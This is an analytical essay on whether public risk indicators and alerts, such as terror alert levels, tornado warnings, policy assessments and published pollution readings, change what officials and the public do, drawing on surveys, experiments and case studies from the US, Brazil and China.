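Suppose an attack is imminent in 1 percent of weeks, and officials raise the alert in 80 percent of those weeks. In 1,000 weeks, 10 are dangerous, and 8 of those have an alert. If officials also raise the alert in 10 percent of the 990 quiet weeks, that adds 99 false alarms. Only 8 of the 107 alerts are then real, so the chance of danger during an alert is about 7.5 percent. More than nine in ten alerts are false, but danger is still over seven times as likely during an alert as in an average week.

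If more nervous officials also raise the alert in 80 percent of the quiet weeks, there are 792 false alarms, and only 8 of the 800 alerts are real. The chance of danger during an alert is then 1 percent, the same as before the alert. A police force that thinks extra shifts are worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 5 percent should respond to the first system and ignore the second, even if officials call that complacency. The colour code had the same flaw, since the level never fell below yellow and a yellow alert therefore gave people no information.

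Shapiro and Cohen also use Bayes's rule, and add that each city or company cares about an attack on itself. They therefore divide the chance of an attack by the number of places under the alert. If 1,000 places are equally likely to be hit, a 7.5 percent chance of an attack somewhere means a 0.0075 percent chance at each one. An alert for 20 places would mean 0.375 percent each, fifty times higher but still low. This is a strong argument for narrow alerts, and it helps explain why rural communities found the national ones confusing and expensive.

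Nobody knows the false-alarm rate in advance, so people estimate it from experience, and every orange alert that ends with no attack and no arrest makes the next one less believable. The problem is particularly bad for terrorism alerts. People can usually see whether a forecast storm arrived, but an attack deterred by heightened security looks to them like a false alarm, so an alert system can lose trust even when it works. Officials could announce their successes, but the public has reason to doubt them because politicians have an incentive to claim success whether or not they had any.

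### What false alarms do to people

Terrorist attacks are too rare to measure how false alarms change the response to them, so the best evidence comes from weather warnings. For years roughly three in four US tornado warnings were false alarms, and the proportion varied from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used that variation to test whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal.

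Where the proportion of tornado warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. A tornado that would otherwise kill ten people would kill eleven to thirteen. However, the study compared areas and did not observe anyone deciding not to take shelter. Areas with many false alarms could differ in ways that the statistics missed.

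Some local accounts fit the pattern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false before the severe 2011 tornado season, and quotes a man named Spann who has no doubt that the false warnings killed people. In Carnation, Washington, emergency sirens went off falsely several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited, until he found that nobody else was coming.

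Experiments can control what people have experienced, and their results are more modest. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), students played the manager of a town's road crew. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Most also had advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how cautious the program was, so that between 53 and 68 percent of its recommendations to salt were unnecessary.

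Students deciding whether to salt roads made worse decisions with the most cautious program, which recommended salt on 56 of the 60 nights, than with one that recommended it whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent, the point at which salting pays. Their choices were about $37 a night worse on average, when salt and expected penalties together cost about $1,000 a night. The researchers considered this cry-wolf effect moderate in size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Making the program slightly less cautious than the 20 percent rule made no significant difference. The least cautious program produced the fewest false alarms, but it failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze, and students followed its advice less than that of the programs in between.

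Telling students the probability of freezing alongside the advice helped more than cutting false alarms did. It improved their choices by about $59 a night under the 20 percent rule, and they followed the advice more often. When no freeze comes, a recommendation given without a probability looks like a mistake, but a forecast of a 25 percent chance does not. The colours came with no probability, and the department never explained how good the intelligence behind them was.

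Researchers agree that very frequent false alarms do harm but disagree about how much. Laboratory experiments in which students play for a few dollars are a poor guide to how families respond after years of sirens, which may explain why the effect on tornado deaths looks larger than the effect in the laboratory. Field studies also conflict. Most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will leave again for the next one. People also differ over what counts as a false alarm, and some do not count a storm that passes ten miles away.

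Warning less often is not an easy solution either. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties about equally, so the US National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting shorter notice in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Forecasts have to become more accurate, which is much harder to achieve for terrorism than for storms.

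### What replaced the colours

In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, then the homeland security secretary, set up a task force to review the colour-coded alert system. The department scrapped it in 2011 and introduced the National Terrorism Advisory System. City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* quotes the department's promise that "when a credible threat develops that could impact the public, we will tell you".

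The new system began with two kinds of alert. An Elevated alert warns of a credible threat with no precise time or place, and an Imminent alert warns of one that is specific and close. Each includes a summary of the threat, the areas affected, advice on what to do, and an expiry date, so an alert ends unless officials renew it. In *National Terrorism Threat Level*, an approving review for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Zuckerman (2012) noted that the Department of Homeland Security had issued no alerts in the first year or more, not even when police stepped up their vigilance after the killing of Osama bin Laden. The department later added a milder notice, the bulletin, described in its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*.

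This design avoids the old system's worst fault, but silence informs people only if they believe the government would warn them of a threat. The 2026 war with Iran tested that belief. After American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the department issued a public bulletin, which expired in September. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the department sent police forces a bulletin about possible lone attackers and cyberattacks but issued nothing to the public, as Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026) reported two days later. The public website carried a notice that nobody had updated the site since 17 February, because Congress had not funded the department. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion piece in a homeland security magazine, called the silence hard to justify,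 since the risk of retaliation was at least as great as in 2025.

Police in New York, Washington and Los Angeles added patrols anyway. They had the private bulletin, but they also knew from the news that a war had started, so the bulletin's effect is unclear. A week later the White House held back another bulletin for state and local police. An official told Reuters that it was badly written and lacked insight (*White House halts federal security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats*, 2026). *‘A lack of consistency’* (Talcott, 2026) found officials divided over how openly to warn the public. One called such notices mostly "theater" but thought that holding them back made small matters look large. The White House denied that it had blocked anything.

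Critics still suspect political motives now that the colour-coded levels are gone, but their complaint has changed. They accused the White House in 2004 of warning too much to help a president, and in 2026 of warning too little. Nobody seems to have measured whether police or the public respond better to the new notices than to the old levels. The public still learns of some warnings second-hand. In September 2026 the FBI and other agencies circulated a bulletin about possible attacks around the anniversary of 11 September, and ABC30 Fresno's *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary warns foreign terrorist groups continue* (2026) described it from a copy that ABC News had reviewed.

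## Do officials see published indicators and change their minds?

The Doomsday Clock and the colour-coded alerts could influence policy only if officials noticed them and took them seriously. The evidence on whether they did is mostly speeches, anecdotes and a few polls. Some researchers have surveyed officials about which outside ratings and reports influence their governments. Others have run experiments in which they gave information to some officials but not others, then compared what the two groups believed or did.

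### What officials say influences them

AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, spent nearly five years compiling a list of about 55,000 people who knew how governments had made policy in 126 poorer countries and territories. More than half had worked for those governments. The rest worked for aid donors, campaign groups or business associations, or were independent experts. In 2014 AidData emailed a survey to 43,427 of them, and 6,744 took part, including 47 heads of state or government.

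Each participant saw a list of "external assessments" covering their country, policy area and years in the job, and ticked the ones they knew. They then rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of those had influenced the government's decision to pursue particular reforms. The list of a hundred or so assessments is much broader than public risk indicators. It includes rankings such as Doing Business, the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of national economies and the European Union's agreements with its neighbours. Few of them measure a danger. The closest to a public warning is the blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that names countries doing too little to stop money laundering.

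*The Marketplace of Ideas for Policy Change* (Parks, Rice and Custer, 2015) reports that on average only 29 percent of participants who saw an assessment on their list had heard of it. Better-known assessments also got higher scores for influence, which the paper takes as a reason to invest in marketing. Marketing may increase influence, but the relationship could also run the other way, since officials are more likely to hear about an assessment that their government already takes seriously.

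PISA scored highest for influence on the decision to reform. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses these tests of fifteen-year-olds in maths, reading and science to compare school systems. Governments get no money for doing well in them. Two kinds of EU agreement that reward reform with access to European markets also made the top ten. The Ibrahim Index of African Governance, the Global Integrity Index and the Open Budget Index, all from non-governmental organisations, were near the bottom. Parks and colleagues suggest that leaders are less interested in reforms that threaten powerful people.

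Parks and Masaki (2017), in *When Do Global Performance Assessments Influence Policy Behavior?*, used only government officials' answers to look for features of an assessment that go with higher scores. Other things being equal, assessments from international bodies scored 0.34 to 0.39 points higher than those from non-governmental organisations. That is a bad sign for indicators like the Doomsday Clock, which a non-governmental organisation publishes. Scores were also higher when the assessed government had taken part, for example by supplying data or commenting before publication. The difference was 0.25 points for assessments of a single country and 0.43 for those that compared countries. Parks and Masaki explain this by saying that officials who help with an assessment know which reforms will improve their result. They concede that involvement could also let governments manipulate the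 assessment.

Assessments that anyone could read free online scored about the same for influence as restricted ones. If officials acted mainly to avoid embarrassment in front of voters, the public assessments should have scored higher. The test is crude, because journalists can obtain restricted reports and public ones may go unread. Officials may also be reluctant to say that bad publicity forced them to act. Still, the result does not support the idea that publication itself makes an assessment influential.

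Most assessments had less influence on the design of reforms than on the decision to pursue them, though the average drop was only 4 percent. The money-laundering blacklist was an exception. Countries on it can get technical help to fix the problem from the IMF, the World Bank and the US Treasury.

### How far to trust the answers

Only 15.5 percent of those who received the survey took part. The rate was 13 percent among government officials and 25 percent among independent experts. AidData checked that participants resembled the full list by sex, country and type of institution, which is more than most surveys of officials do. It could not check whether participants and non-participants had similar opinions of outside assessments, and officials who find such assessments useless had little reason to respond.

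The scores also exclude officials who had never heard of the assessment. About 3,400 government officials took part, but only 1,788 rated any assessment, mostly because the others knew none well enough. A score of 3 is therefore a rating of an assessment's influence by officials who knew of it.

Participants reported which assessments were influential more reliably than they explained why. In AidData's *Who do developing world leaders listen to and why?*, one common explanation for the influence of assessments of single countries was money tied to the result. But when Parks and colleagues compared the influence scores, they found only weak evidence that financial rewards mattered. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's criteria, which decide who gets large US grants, ranked in the bottom fifth for influence on the design of reforms.

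There is little sign that officials flattered the organisations that fund them, although nearly 30 percent of participants had worked for a US aid agency or embassy. Participants who dealt more with donors did not give higher scores overall, and assessments by the US government scored rather low.

A more serious doubt is whether officials can know what their government would have done without the assessment. In 2015 the head of Global Integrity, the organisation behind one of the low-scoring indexes, suggested that leaders might cite whatever advice "supports what they wanted to do anyway". An official who saw this happen could honestly report that the assessment was influential. Parks and Masaki reply that officials are closer to the decisions than anyone else, and that studies of policy outcomes have to separate an assessment's effect from many other causes.

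 The survey is good evidence of which assessments reach officials and weaker evidence that an assessment changed a decision.

AidData repeated its survey in 2017, 2020 and 2024. *Listening to Leaders 2025* (AidData, 2025) combines more than 13,000 responses from 148 countries and territories, but it covers how leaders rate donors and international agencies rather than published assessments, so it does not update the 2014 scores.

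### Getting officials to look

Experiments don't rely on officials to explain their own decisions. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) offered 2,346 US legislators a dashboard of their constituents' policy opinions, based on a large 2016 survey of voters. Most of them must have been state legislators, since Congress has only 535 members. Earlier research had found that legislators often misjudge the opinions of the people who elect them, and this information was free.

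In two experiments by Kalla and Porter, few legislators opened a dashboard about their constituents despite a lot of outreach: 11 percent in one and 2.3 percent in the other. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents afterwards. Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist facts, but the evidence for low take-up is stronger. Even at the higher rate, fewer than 260 of the 2,346 legislators would have opened the dashboard, and a modest improvement is hard to detect in a group that small.

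In the toy rule's terms, the dashboard informed legislators about S, the political damage from doing nothing. S influences officials only to the extent that they perceive it. *Elites misperceive the public*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, discusses research showing that people in politics misread the public partly because they assume others share their opinions. A legislator who isn't worried about a danger may therefore assume that voters aren't either. Concern that shows up only in polls would do little to correct this assumption, but a crowd outside the office might.

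Legislators respond to some corrections once they are paying attention. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports a survey experiment with 534 state legislators, in which correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party reduced support for undemocratic practices. These legislators had already agreed to take a survey, so the experiment did not test whether they would read the information on their own. It also measured opinions, which are easier to change than a vote on a budget.

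Employers can give officials a reason to look for evidence. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes a study in Ethiopia by Daniel Rogger and Ravi Somani, in which incentives to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced the errors in civil servants' beliefs.

Some officials learn nothing from a published indicator because they already know what it shows. *Never Change a Winning Policy?*, which combines an experiment on local politicians with data from Norway's 428 municipalities, found that the politicians were on average well informed about how their schools performed. The study attributes this to well-informed residents who hold them to account. School performance strongly affected whether politicians wanted to change how schools were governed, but had little to do with whether they wanted to change school resources. Pollution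 regulators are often in the same position, since they may have the readings before the public does.

### What evidence does to beliefs

Brazilian mayors wanted information more than the American legislators did. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which mayors knew and trusted. In one experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers had given them tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, which they could trade for the result of a study of such a programme. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

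Officials who saw a study's result moved their estimates towards it. They moved further for large studies than for small ones, but gave studies from developing countries no more weight than American ones. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Aidan Coville of the World Bank asked whether officials shift their beliefs by the right amount. They ran their experiments mainly at workshops where government staff, aid workers and researchers met to plan evaluations of development programmes. The standard for comparison is Bayes's rule, which for this kind of evidence works out as

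new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the study deserves. It equals a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the old belief, a measure of how unsure the official was, and b is the variance of the study result, a measure of its imprecision.

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and k, the weight given to a new study, is 0.5. A study that finds 5 points should move the estimate to 4, and one that finds 1 point should move it to 2. Vivalt and Coville model optimism as reading every result as slightly better than it is. If the official reads each result as half a point higher, the estimates become 4.25 and 2.25. The better result then raises the estimate by 1.25 points, while the worse one lowers it by only 0.75, although both are 2 points away from what the official expected.

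Officials can also get k, the weight they give a study, wrong. If a is 1, the correct weight is 0.8 for a precise study with b = 0.25 and 0.2 for an imprecise one with b = 4. Officials who don't consider precision enough will give the two studies more similar weights.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that participants responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, which shows how precise a result is. Together, these errors could lead people to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than Bayes's rule would justify, with a range of uncertainty 31 percent too narrow. Researchers and policymakers made the errors to about the same degree. Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did, and were more certain, even though they said they knew the programmes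 less well.

Whether officials favour good news is not settled. Only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the workshops completed Vivalt and Coville's survey, mostly because they had time for it only during breaks, and people who attend a week-long workshop on evaluation are unusually interested in evidence. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and found little sign of it, though their estimates were imprecise and they did not measure how certain the officials were. The two studies agree more about precision, as the Brazilian officials also seemed to respond less to sample size than Bayes's rule requires. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a confidence interval. Publishers of risk indicators might therefore benefit from stating how many monitors or records a reading is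 based on, but neither experiment tested risk indicators.

It is also unclear whether a bias towards good news about programmes would carry over to dangers. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* describes a study of the public in which strong believers in man-made climate change responded far more to unexpectedly bad news about warming than to unexpectedly good news. Ministers may likewise give more weight to readings that fit their existing worry or doubt about a danger.

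### Advice is cheaper to follow than a warning

The Brazilian study also measured whether policy changed. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described studies showing that the letters work, and mayors left with a printed summary. Of those invited, 37.9 percent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, researchers asked municipal staff whether their town sent such letters. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent did, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

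The 10-point increase applies to mayors who attended. If the session made no difference to those who stayed away, the average invited mayor became only about 4 points more likely to adopt the letters (0.379 × 10). This is still impressive for a 45-minute session. Mayors who could not run again were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, which suggests that mayors were responding to the information rather than to voters. It is less clear which part of the session caused the effect. The session may simply have reminded mayors that tax collection matters, although they became no more likely to adopt financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy.

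Unlike a warning, a reminder letter is cheap and simple, and it brings in money. An official who learns from a warning that a danger is greater than they thought often has to find a remedy, pay for it and defend it to people who may never see the harm it prevented.

Under the toy rule, whether a change in belief leads to action depends on the cost of acting. In the earlier example, acting cost 10, and a reading that doubled the probability of harm from 0.04 to 0.08 was enough to make the official act. An official who gives that reading only half weight moves to 0.06, gets 0.06 × 150 = 9, and does nothing, but would act if the measure cost 8. Experiments with cheap policies can therefore find that information changes what officials do, even if the same shift in belief would not lead them to build an expensive flood defence or cut back a profitable industry.

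Hjort and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that future work should test whether a lack of information is what holds back expensive policies. Their experiment on children's programmes concerned an expensive policy, but it measured only officials' beliefs and how much they would pay for practical advice on running such a programme. Vivalt and Coville's results apply to warnings only by analogy. Kalla and Porter's dashboard is closer in form to a public risk indicator, and its lesson about attention probably applies to such indicators too, but it showed legislators what voters thought, not information about a danger. The Norwegian study comes closest to testing how officials respond to a bad reading on their own performance, but it measured which reforms politicians said they wanted, not which ones they passed.

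### The experiment nobody has run

No study has randomly exposed national decision-makers to a risk index and then measured whether policy changed. Such a study would be easier to start with local governments. Researchers could give half of the mayors at a convention a flood-risk rating for their own town, then compare the two groups' drainage budgets two years later. This would test whether officials act on a warning when doing so costs money, although a mayor's response to a flood rating may not predict a president's response to a nuclear one.

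A randomised trial with national governments could test only the effect of a briefing about a published index, because every government could look up the index itself. There are also too few governments for a reliable trial. Suppose researchers briefed 95 governments and left another 95 alone, and about a third would have adopted the recommended measure anyway, as in Brazil. Chance could then produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the groups. An effect as large as that of the Brazilian tax sessions could not be distinguished from chance, even if every invited government sent someone to the briefing.

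## Does publishing pollution readings make governments act?

There are too few national governments for a reliable trial of a risk indicator, but there are many more local regulators. China has 333 prefecture-level cities, each with an environmental bureau that enforces national pollution limits. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment across all of these cities that tested whether the bureaus behave differently when the public is watching.

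### Breaking the limits in plain view

China's environment ministry continuously monitors the country's largest polluters. Since 2013 it has required local authorities to publish each plant's emissions hour by hour, next to the legal limits. By January 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75 percent of China's industrial air and water pollution. Many countries have made companies disclose emissions since the United States started its Toxics Release Inventory in the 1980s, but no other country monitors so many plants continuously.

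Anyone, including the officials responsible for stopping them, could see which plants were breaking the law. Even so, more than 33 percent of the plants exceeded a pollution limit at some point in 2019.

The researchers visited two environmental bureaus and went along on inspections to find out why. Almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed to meet the limits, but some switched it off at times to save energy. Local politicians, who influence regulators' careers, unofficially ordered the bureaus not to harm production or jobs. Imposing a large fine was slow, since a bureau had to inspect the plant, issue a warning, wait a month and inspect again. Regulators therefore had good reason to leave a violation alone, but only until people got angry about it, because they knew a protest over pollution could end their careers.

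### Complaining in private and in public

The experiment ran from May to December 2020. The researchers randomly divided the plants into three groups and planned a different response to violations in each.

The researchers recruited volunteers through three environmental groups to complain when plants broke a pollution limit. The volunteers did nothing about violations by plants in the control group, about a seventh of the total. For five-sevenths of the plants, a volunteer complained privately, by sending the bureau a direct message on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, using the government's complaints website or hotline, or phoning the plant itself. For the last seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint publicly on Weibo and tagged the bureau's account. The private and public complaints used nearly the same wording and did not mention any organisation.

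Many apparent violations were errors, such as high readings from a plant that had stopped production. Twelve graduate students, who did not know which group each plant was in, checked 12,596 apparent violations and confirmed 5,366. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

On an average day, about 9.4 of every 1,000 plants in the control group broke a limit. Private complaints reduced this to about 7, or by roughly 25 percent, and public complaints reduced it to fewer than 4, or by more than 60 percent. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent and a standard measure of organic water pollution by 3.7 percent. Under private complaints, both measures fell so little that the change could have been due to chance.

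Most of the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. When the public complained, more of these plants' readings fell below 40 percent of the limit, as one would expect if the plants had switched their pollution-control equipment back on.

The researchers also varied how popular the public complaints looked. They paid a social media company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the posts, while the other posts got fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to 15.5 percent of the ordinary posts and were about 40 percent more likely to reply to the boosted ones. They also wrote replies twice as long to the boosted posts and were nearly 65 percent more likely to provide proof of a site inspection.

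### Why this was the effect of publicity

Most studies of published indicators cannot separate the information effect from the publicity effect, because the target and the public learn the reading at about the same time. In this case, the regulators had the readings before any volunteer wrote to them. Private and public complaints used nearly the same words and showed the regulator that somebody minded, but the regulator also knew that other people could see the public ones. The gap between a 25 percent and a 60 percent fall is therefore a good measure of the publicity effect. In the toy rule's terms, p and L stayed the same and S went up.

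The test with likes and shares is stricter still, because both sets of posts were public and differed only in how popular they seemed.

The researchers looked for other explanations and found little support for them. The public posts did not lead other citizens to complain. Plants did not seem to be falsifying their data, since missing hours and suspiciously low readings were no more common after complaints. To test whether regulators feared their superiors more than the public, volunteers added a threat to half of the private Weibo messages to go to a higher level of government if nothing happened. This made no measurable difference, and neither did threats to contact a newspaper, although that estimate was less precise.

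Buntaine and colleagues favour the explanation that public posts moved regulators' attention from economic growth towards preventing unrest. Bureau chiefs in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is closer, responded more to public posts than chiefs in their first two years. Before the experiment, plants under the later-term chiefs had broken the limits more often. Both findings fit the idea that ambitious officials tolerate pollution until they think it might cause trouble. They are weaker evidence than the main results, because the researchers could not randomly assign officials to career stages.

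Complaints might only have moved inspectors from one plant to another. To check this, the researchers assigned 95 percent of plants to the complaint groups in some cities (60 percent of them) and 70 percent of plants in the rest. If inspectors were neglecting the plants that nobody complained about, those plants should have polluted more in the cities with more complaints, but they did not. Separate monitoring stations measured 3.5 percent less sulphur dioxide in the air of the cities with more complaints, though chance alone could produce a gap that large up to one time in ten. Every city had some complaints, so the experiment could not compare their air with that of a city that had none.

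### How far the result goes

Outside experts rated the experiment fairly highly. The Unjournal, a platform that pays experts to evaluate working papers in public, commissioned evaluations of a 2023 version. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) ranked 45 social-science papers by their average rating from the platform's evaluators, and the paper on the experiment came 12th. Each paper had only about two evaluators, so the exact rank means little.

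The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only the enforcement of existing law. The pollution limits were already in force, the bureaus had a duty to enforce them and most large plants had the equipment to comply, so the public only had to get officials to do their jobs. An inspection that would not otherwise have happened is a policy change, but an easy one, like the Brazilian mayors' reminder letters about taxes. The experiment gives no evidence that ten likes on a post would persuade a government to pass a stricter limit or close a profitable industry.

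The complaints were also unusually specific. Each named a plant, a violation and the office responsible for dealing with it, while a clock or a national alert level includes none of these details.

The hourly readings had been public for seven years before the experiment, and a third of the plants were still breaking the limits. Publication helped once somebody used the readings to complain, which took a volunteer less than five minutes. The researchers calculate that there would be about 51,000 fewer violations a year if every violation got a public complaint and regulators kept responding as they did in the experiment.

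That assumption may be too optimistic. The volunteers filed fewer than nine complaints per city on average over eight months, and only a minority were public, so the experiment did not test how a bureau would respond to hundreds of public posts. Regulators responded to public posts because they feared unrest, but if they received many of them and no protest followed, they might start ignoring them, just as Phoenix stopped putting its police on longer shifts for orange alerts. They might also learn that people can buy likes. However, the effect on violations grew during the experiment and had not begun to fade when it ended.

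China's political system matters too, though the direction of its effect is hard to know. Chinese officials do not face competitive elections, which might make them less responsive to complaints, but they are punished more severely for disorder than a typical regulator in a democracy. In McCubbins and Schwartz's theory of fire alarms, legislators respond to complaints because they want votes, whereas local officials in China seem to respond because a complaint could be the start of a protest.

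### US embassies start measuring the air

The Chinese experiment began long after the readings became public, so it cannot show what happens when a city first gets reliable readings. The US State Department created a test of this almost by accident. In 2008 its embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly measurements of fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. The department later installed monitors at diplomatic posts in dozens of other countries.

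Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, compared cities that got a US monitor with cities that did not. Their data covered 466 cities in 136 countries outside the OECD from 1998 to 2019, and 50 of the cities had a US monitor by 2020. Few of those 50 had good monitoring before, so they estimated pollution from satellite data, which also cover years without ground measurements.

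Using difference-in-differences, Jha and La Nauze estimated that tweeting readings from embassy air monitors lowered fine particles by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. For comparison, China's average in 2018 was about 41. They valued the early deaths avoided at $127 million a year for the median city. Google searches for terms such as "air quality" also rose after a nearby embassy began tweeting, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which suggests that residents noticed.

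The study therefore has evidence that people paid attention to the readings and that the air got cleaner, but much less on what happened in between. La Nauze told the magazine that the US government may have put implicit pressure on local authorities, residents may have campaigned, or individuals may have changed their own behaviour. She added that people may have trusted the readings because the United States had no reason to manipulate them. That fits Kelley and Simmons's view that an indicator depends on the standing of its publisher. Marshall Burke, a Stanford researcher who was not an author, said that awareness had "presumably" led local officials to act. Nobody has yet matched the 50 monitors to new rules, budgets or inspections.

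### Doubts about the embassy study

Rather than choosing cities at random, the State Department put monitors at its own posts, which are mostly in capitals and business centres. Factories may leave such cities, and cleaner buses may reach them, sooner than elsewhere. The department may also have bought monitors first for cities where smog was already a public issue and the government was about to act. Comparing trends in cities with and without monitors before the monitors arrived can reveal some of these differences, but not a clean-air campaign that began at about the same time as the tweets.

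In 2013, when the United States had air pollution monitors in five Chinese cities, China's national government began a major effort to clean the air. Comparing cities with and without a US monitor would remove the effect of that effort only if it cleaned the air equally in both groups.

The satellite measurements have their own problems. A satellite records how much light is blocked by particles in the whole column of air above a city, and a computer model converts this into a concentration at ground level. Scientists then correct the results using ground monitors. The estimates are probably least reliable in places with few monitors, which is where the embassy readings were most valuable. If these corrections included the embassies' readings, the estimates for those cities could also have shifted when an embassy installed a monitor, even if the air had not changed. Jha and La Nauze also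 used a second satellite-based data set as a check.

Diplomats' pay provides another check that does not depend on satellites. The State Department pays its diplomats extra for living in difficult places, partly because of air pollution. That extra pay fell in cities that got a monitor, relative to comparable cities. Hasan and Myllyvirta report in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that the median embassy saved about $34,000 a year, while the monitor cost less than $10,000 a year.

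This supports the main result, but there is another possible explanation. The department sets the extra pay by its own judgement of conditions. If officials had assumed that a city was dirtier than it was, the new monitor's first accurate readings would have led them to reduce the pay even if the air had not improved. However, the savings grew over time, and a one-off correction would probably have shown up soon after the monitor arrived.

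The monitors probably did some good, but it is less certain that they reduced pollution by as much as 2 to 4 micrograms. The Chinese experiment makes an effect more believable because it shows that local officials can respond to public attention. It does not establish how large the effect was, since a tweet about a whole city's air does not identify a polluter.

### What happened in Beijing

Diplomats often cited Beijing as proof that the monitors worked. Gary Locke, then the US ambassador to China, told the Washington Post in 2013 that he had never seen a US government initiative have "such an immediate, dramatic impact in a country".

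The embassy had installed the monitor because it was worried about its staff's health, but Chinese residents soon found the readings, which were often much worse than the official figures. In November 2010 pollution went so far above the scale that the embassy's account described the air as "Crazy Bad", a label the programmers had written as a joke and never expected to appear. The tweet drew a lot of attention online, and people called on the government to act.

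The Chinese government at first called the monitors "illegal" and refused to make changes, according to *Air Clean Up*, an article in the trade magazine *Pollution Solutions*. The government later did roughly what its critics wanted. A national programme to monitor air quality and publish the results in real time began in 2013, and Barwick, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *From Fog to Smog* that it greatly increased public awareness of pollution. In September 2013 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national clean-air plan.

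The embassy's readings seem to be a clear example of an indicator changing policy despite opposition from its target, though the impact was not immediate. The plan came almost three years after the "Crazy Bad" tweet and more than five years after the embassy started publishing readings. Hasan and Myllyvirta, who work for a research group that urges governments to publish air quality data, present the plan and the monitoring as following the tweet.

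From about 10 to 23 January 2013, a layer of trapped air held severe smog over much of northeastern China. The domestic and foreign press covered it widely, and expatriates called it the "airpocalypse". *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* dates the marked increase in China's efforts, including the expansion of its monitoring network, to the period after this smog. In Kingdon's terms, the smog was a large focusing event, and people could see how bad it was without an embassy's readings.

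The government also had reasons to act that predated the smog. Pollution had caused protests for years, and in 2006, two years before the embassy's first tweet, the environment ministry set up a national centre for pollution complaints.

Even so, the embassy's readings may have made the smog of 2013 harder to dismiss. Beijing had had bad air for a long time, and officials could play it down as long as they controlled the only figures. Once the embassy published its own readings, residents could check the official figures, and the press could report how bad the smog was with a number that the government had not produced. It also seems plausible that the embassy influenced how the government responded. If the government had only wanted to calm people down, it could have closed some factories, but it also began publishing hourly readings, as the embassy had been doing for years.

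I would not credit the embassy's readings in Beijing with the whole clean-air plan. The case covers one city in one country, with no comparison, and the smog alone might have been enough to prompt the plan. It is better evidence that an outside indicator can break a government's control over the figures than that one can produce a national policy.

### Alerts for influential people in five cities

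After the State Department stopped publishing the embassy readings in March 2025, cheaper ways of informing the public became more important. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) describes a pilot in Chiang Mai, Guatemala City, Kanpur, Kigali and Kolkata by the University of Chicago's Energy and Environment Lab. The researchers wanted to combine the reach of the embassy programme with the public pressure of the Chinese experiment.

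The researchers set up an account for each city on X, formerly Twitter, and posted daily estimates of fine-particle pollution based on satellite data and a weather model. To find people who might spread the information, they identified about 44,000 local users and ranked them by influence, using a version of the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A language model then sorted the most influential users into categories such as journalists, officials and campaigners. When pollution spiked, the account tagged some of these users in its post. On Sundays it expressed the city's pollution as an equivalent number of cigarettes smoked.

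The summary gives a figure of about 70,000 views within a month, but according to the results section the team sent 425 alerts over three months. Three months is more plausible, since each city had about 85 posts at roughly one a day. About 53,000 of the views came from two posts that the team paid X to promote, one in Kanpur and one in Kolkata. The other 423 posts averaged 39 views each and received 115 likes in total and almost no replies. The researchers partly blame X's algorithm, which penalises repetitive posts. Repetition is hard to avoid when posting daily pollution readings.

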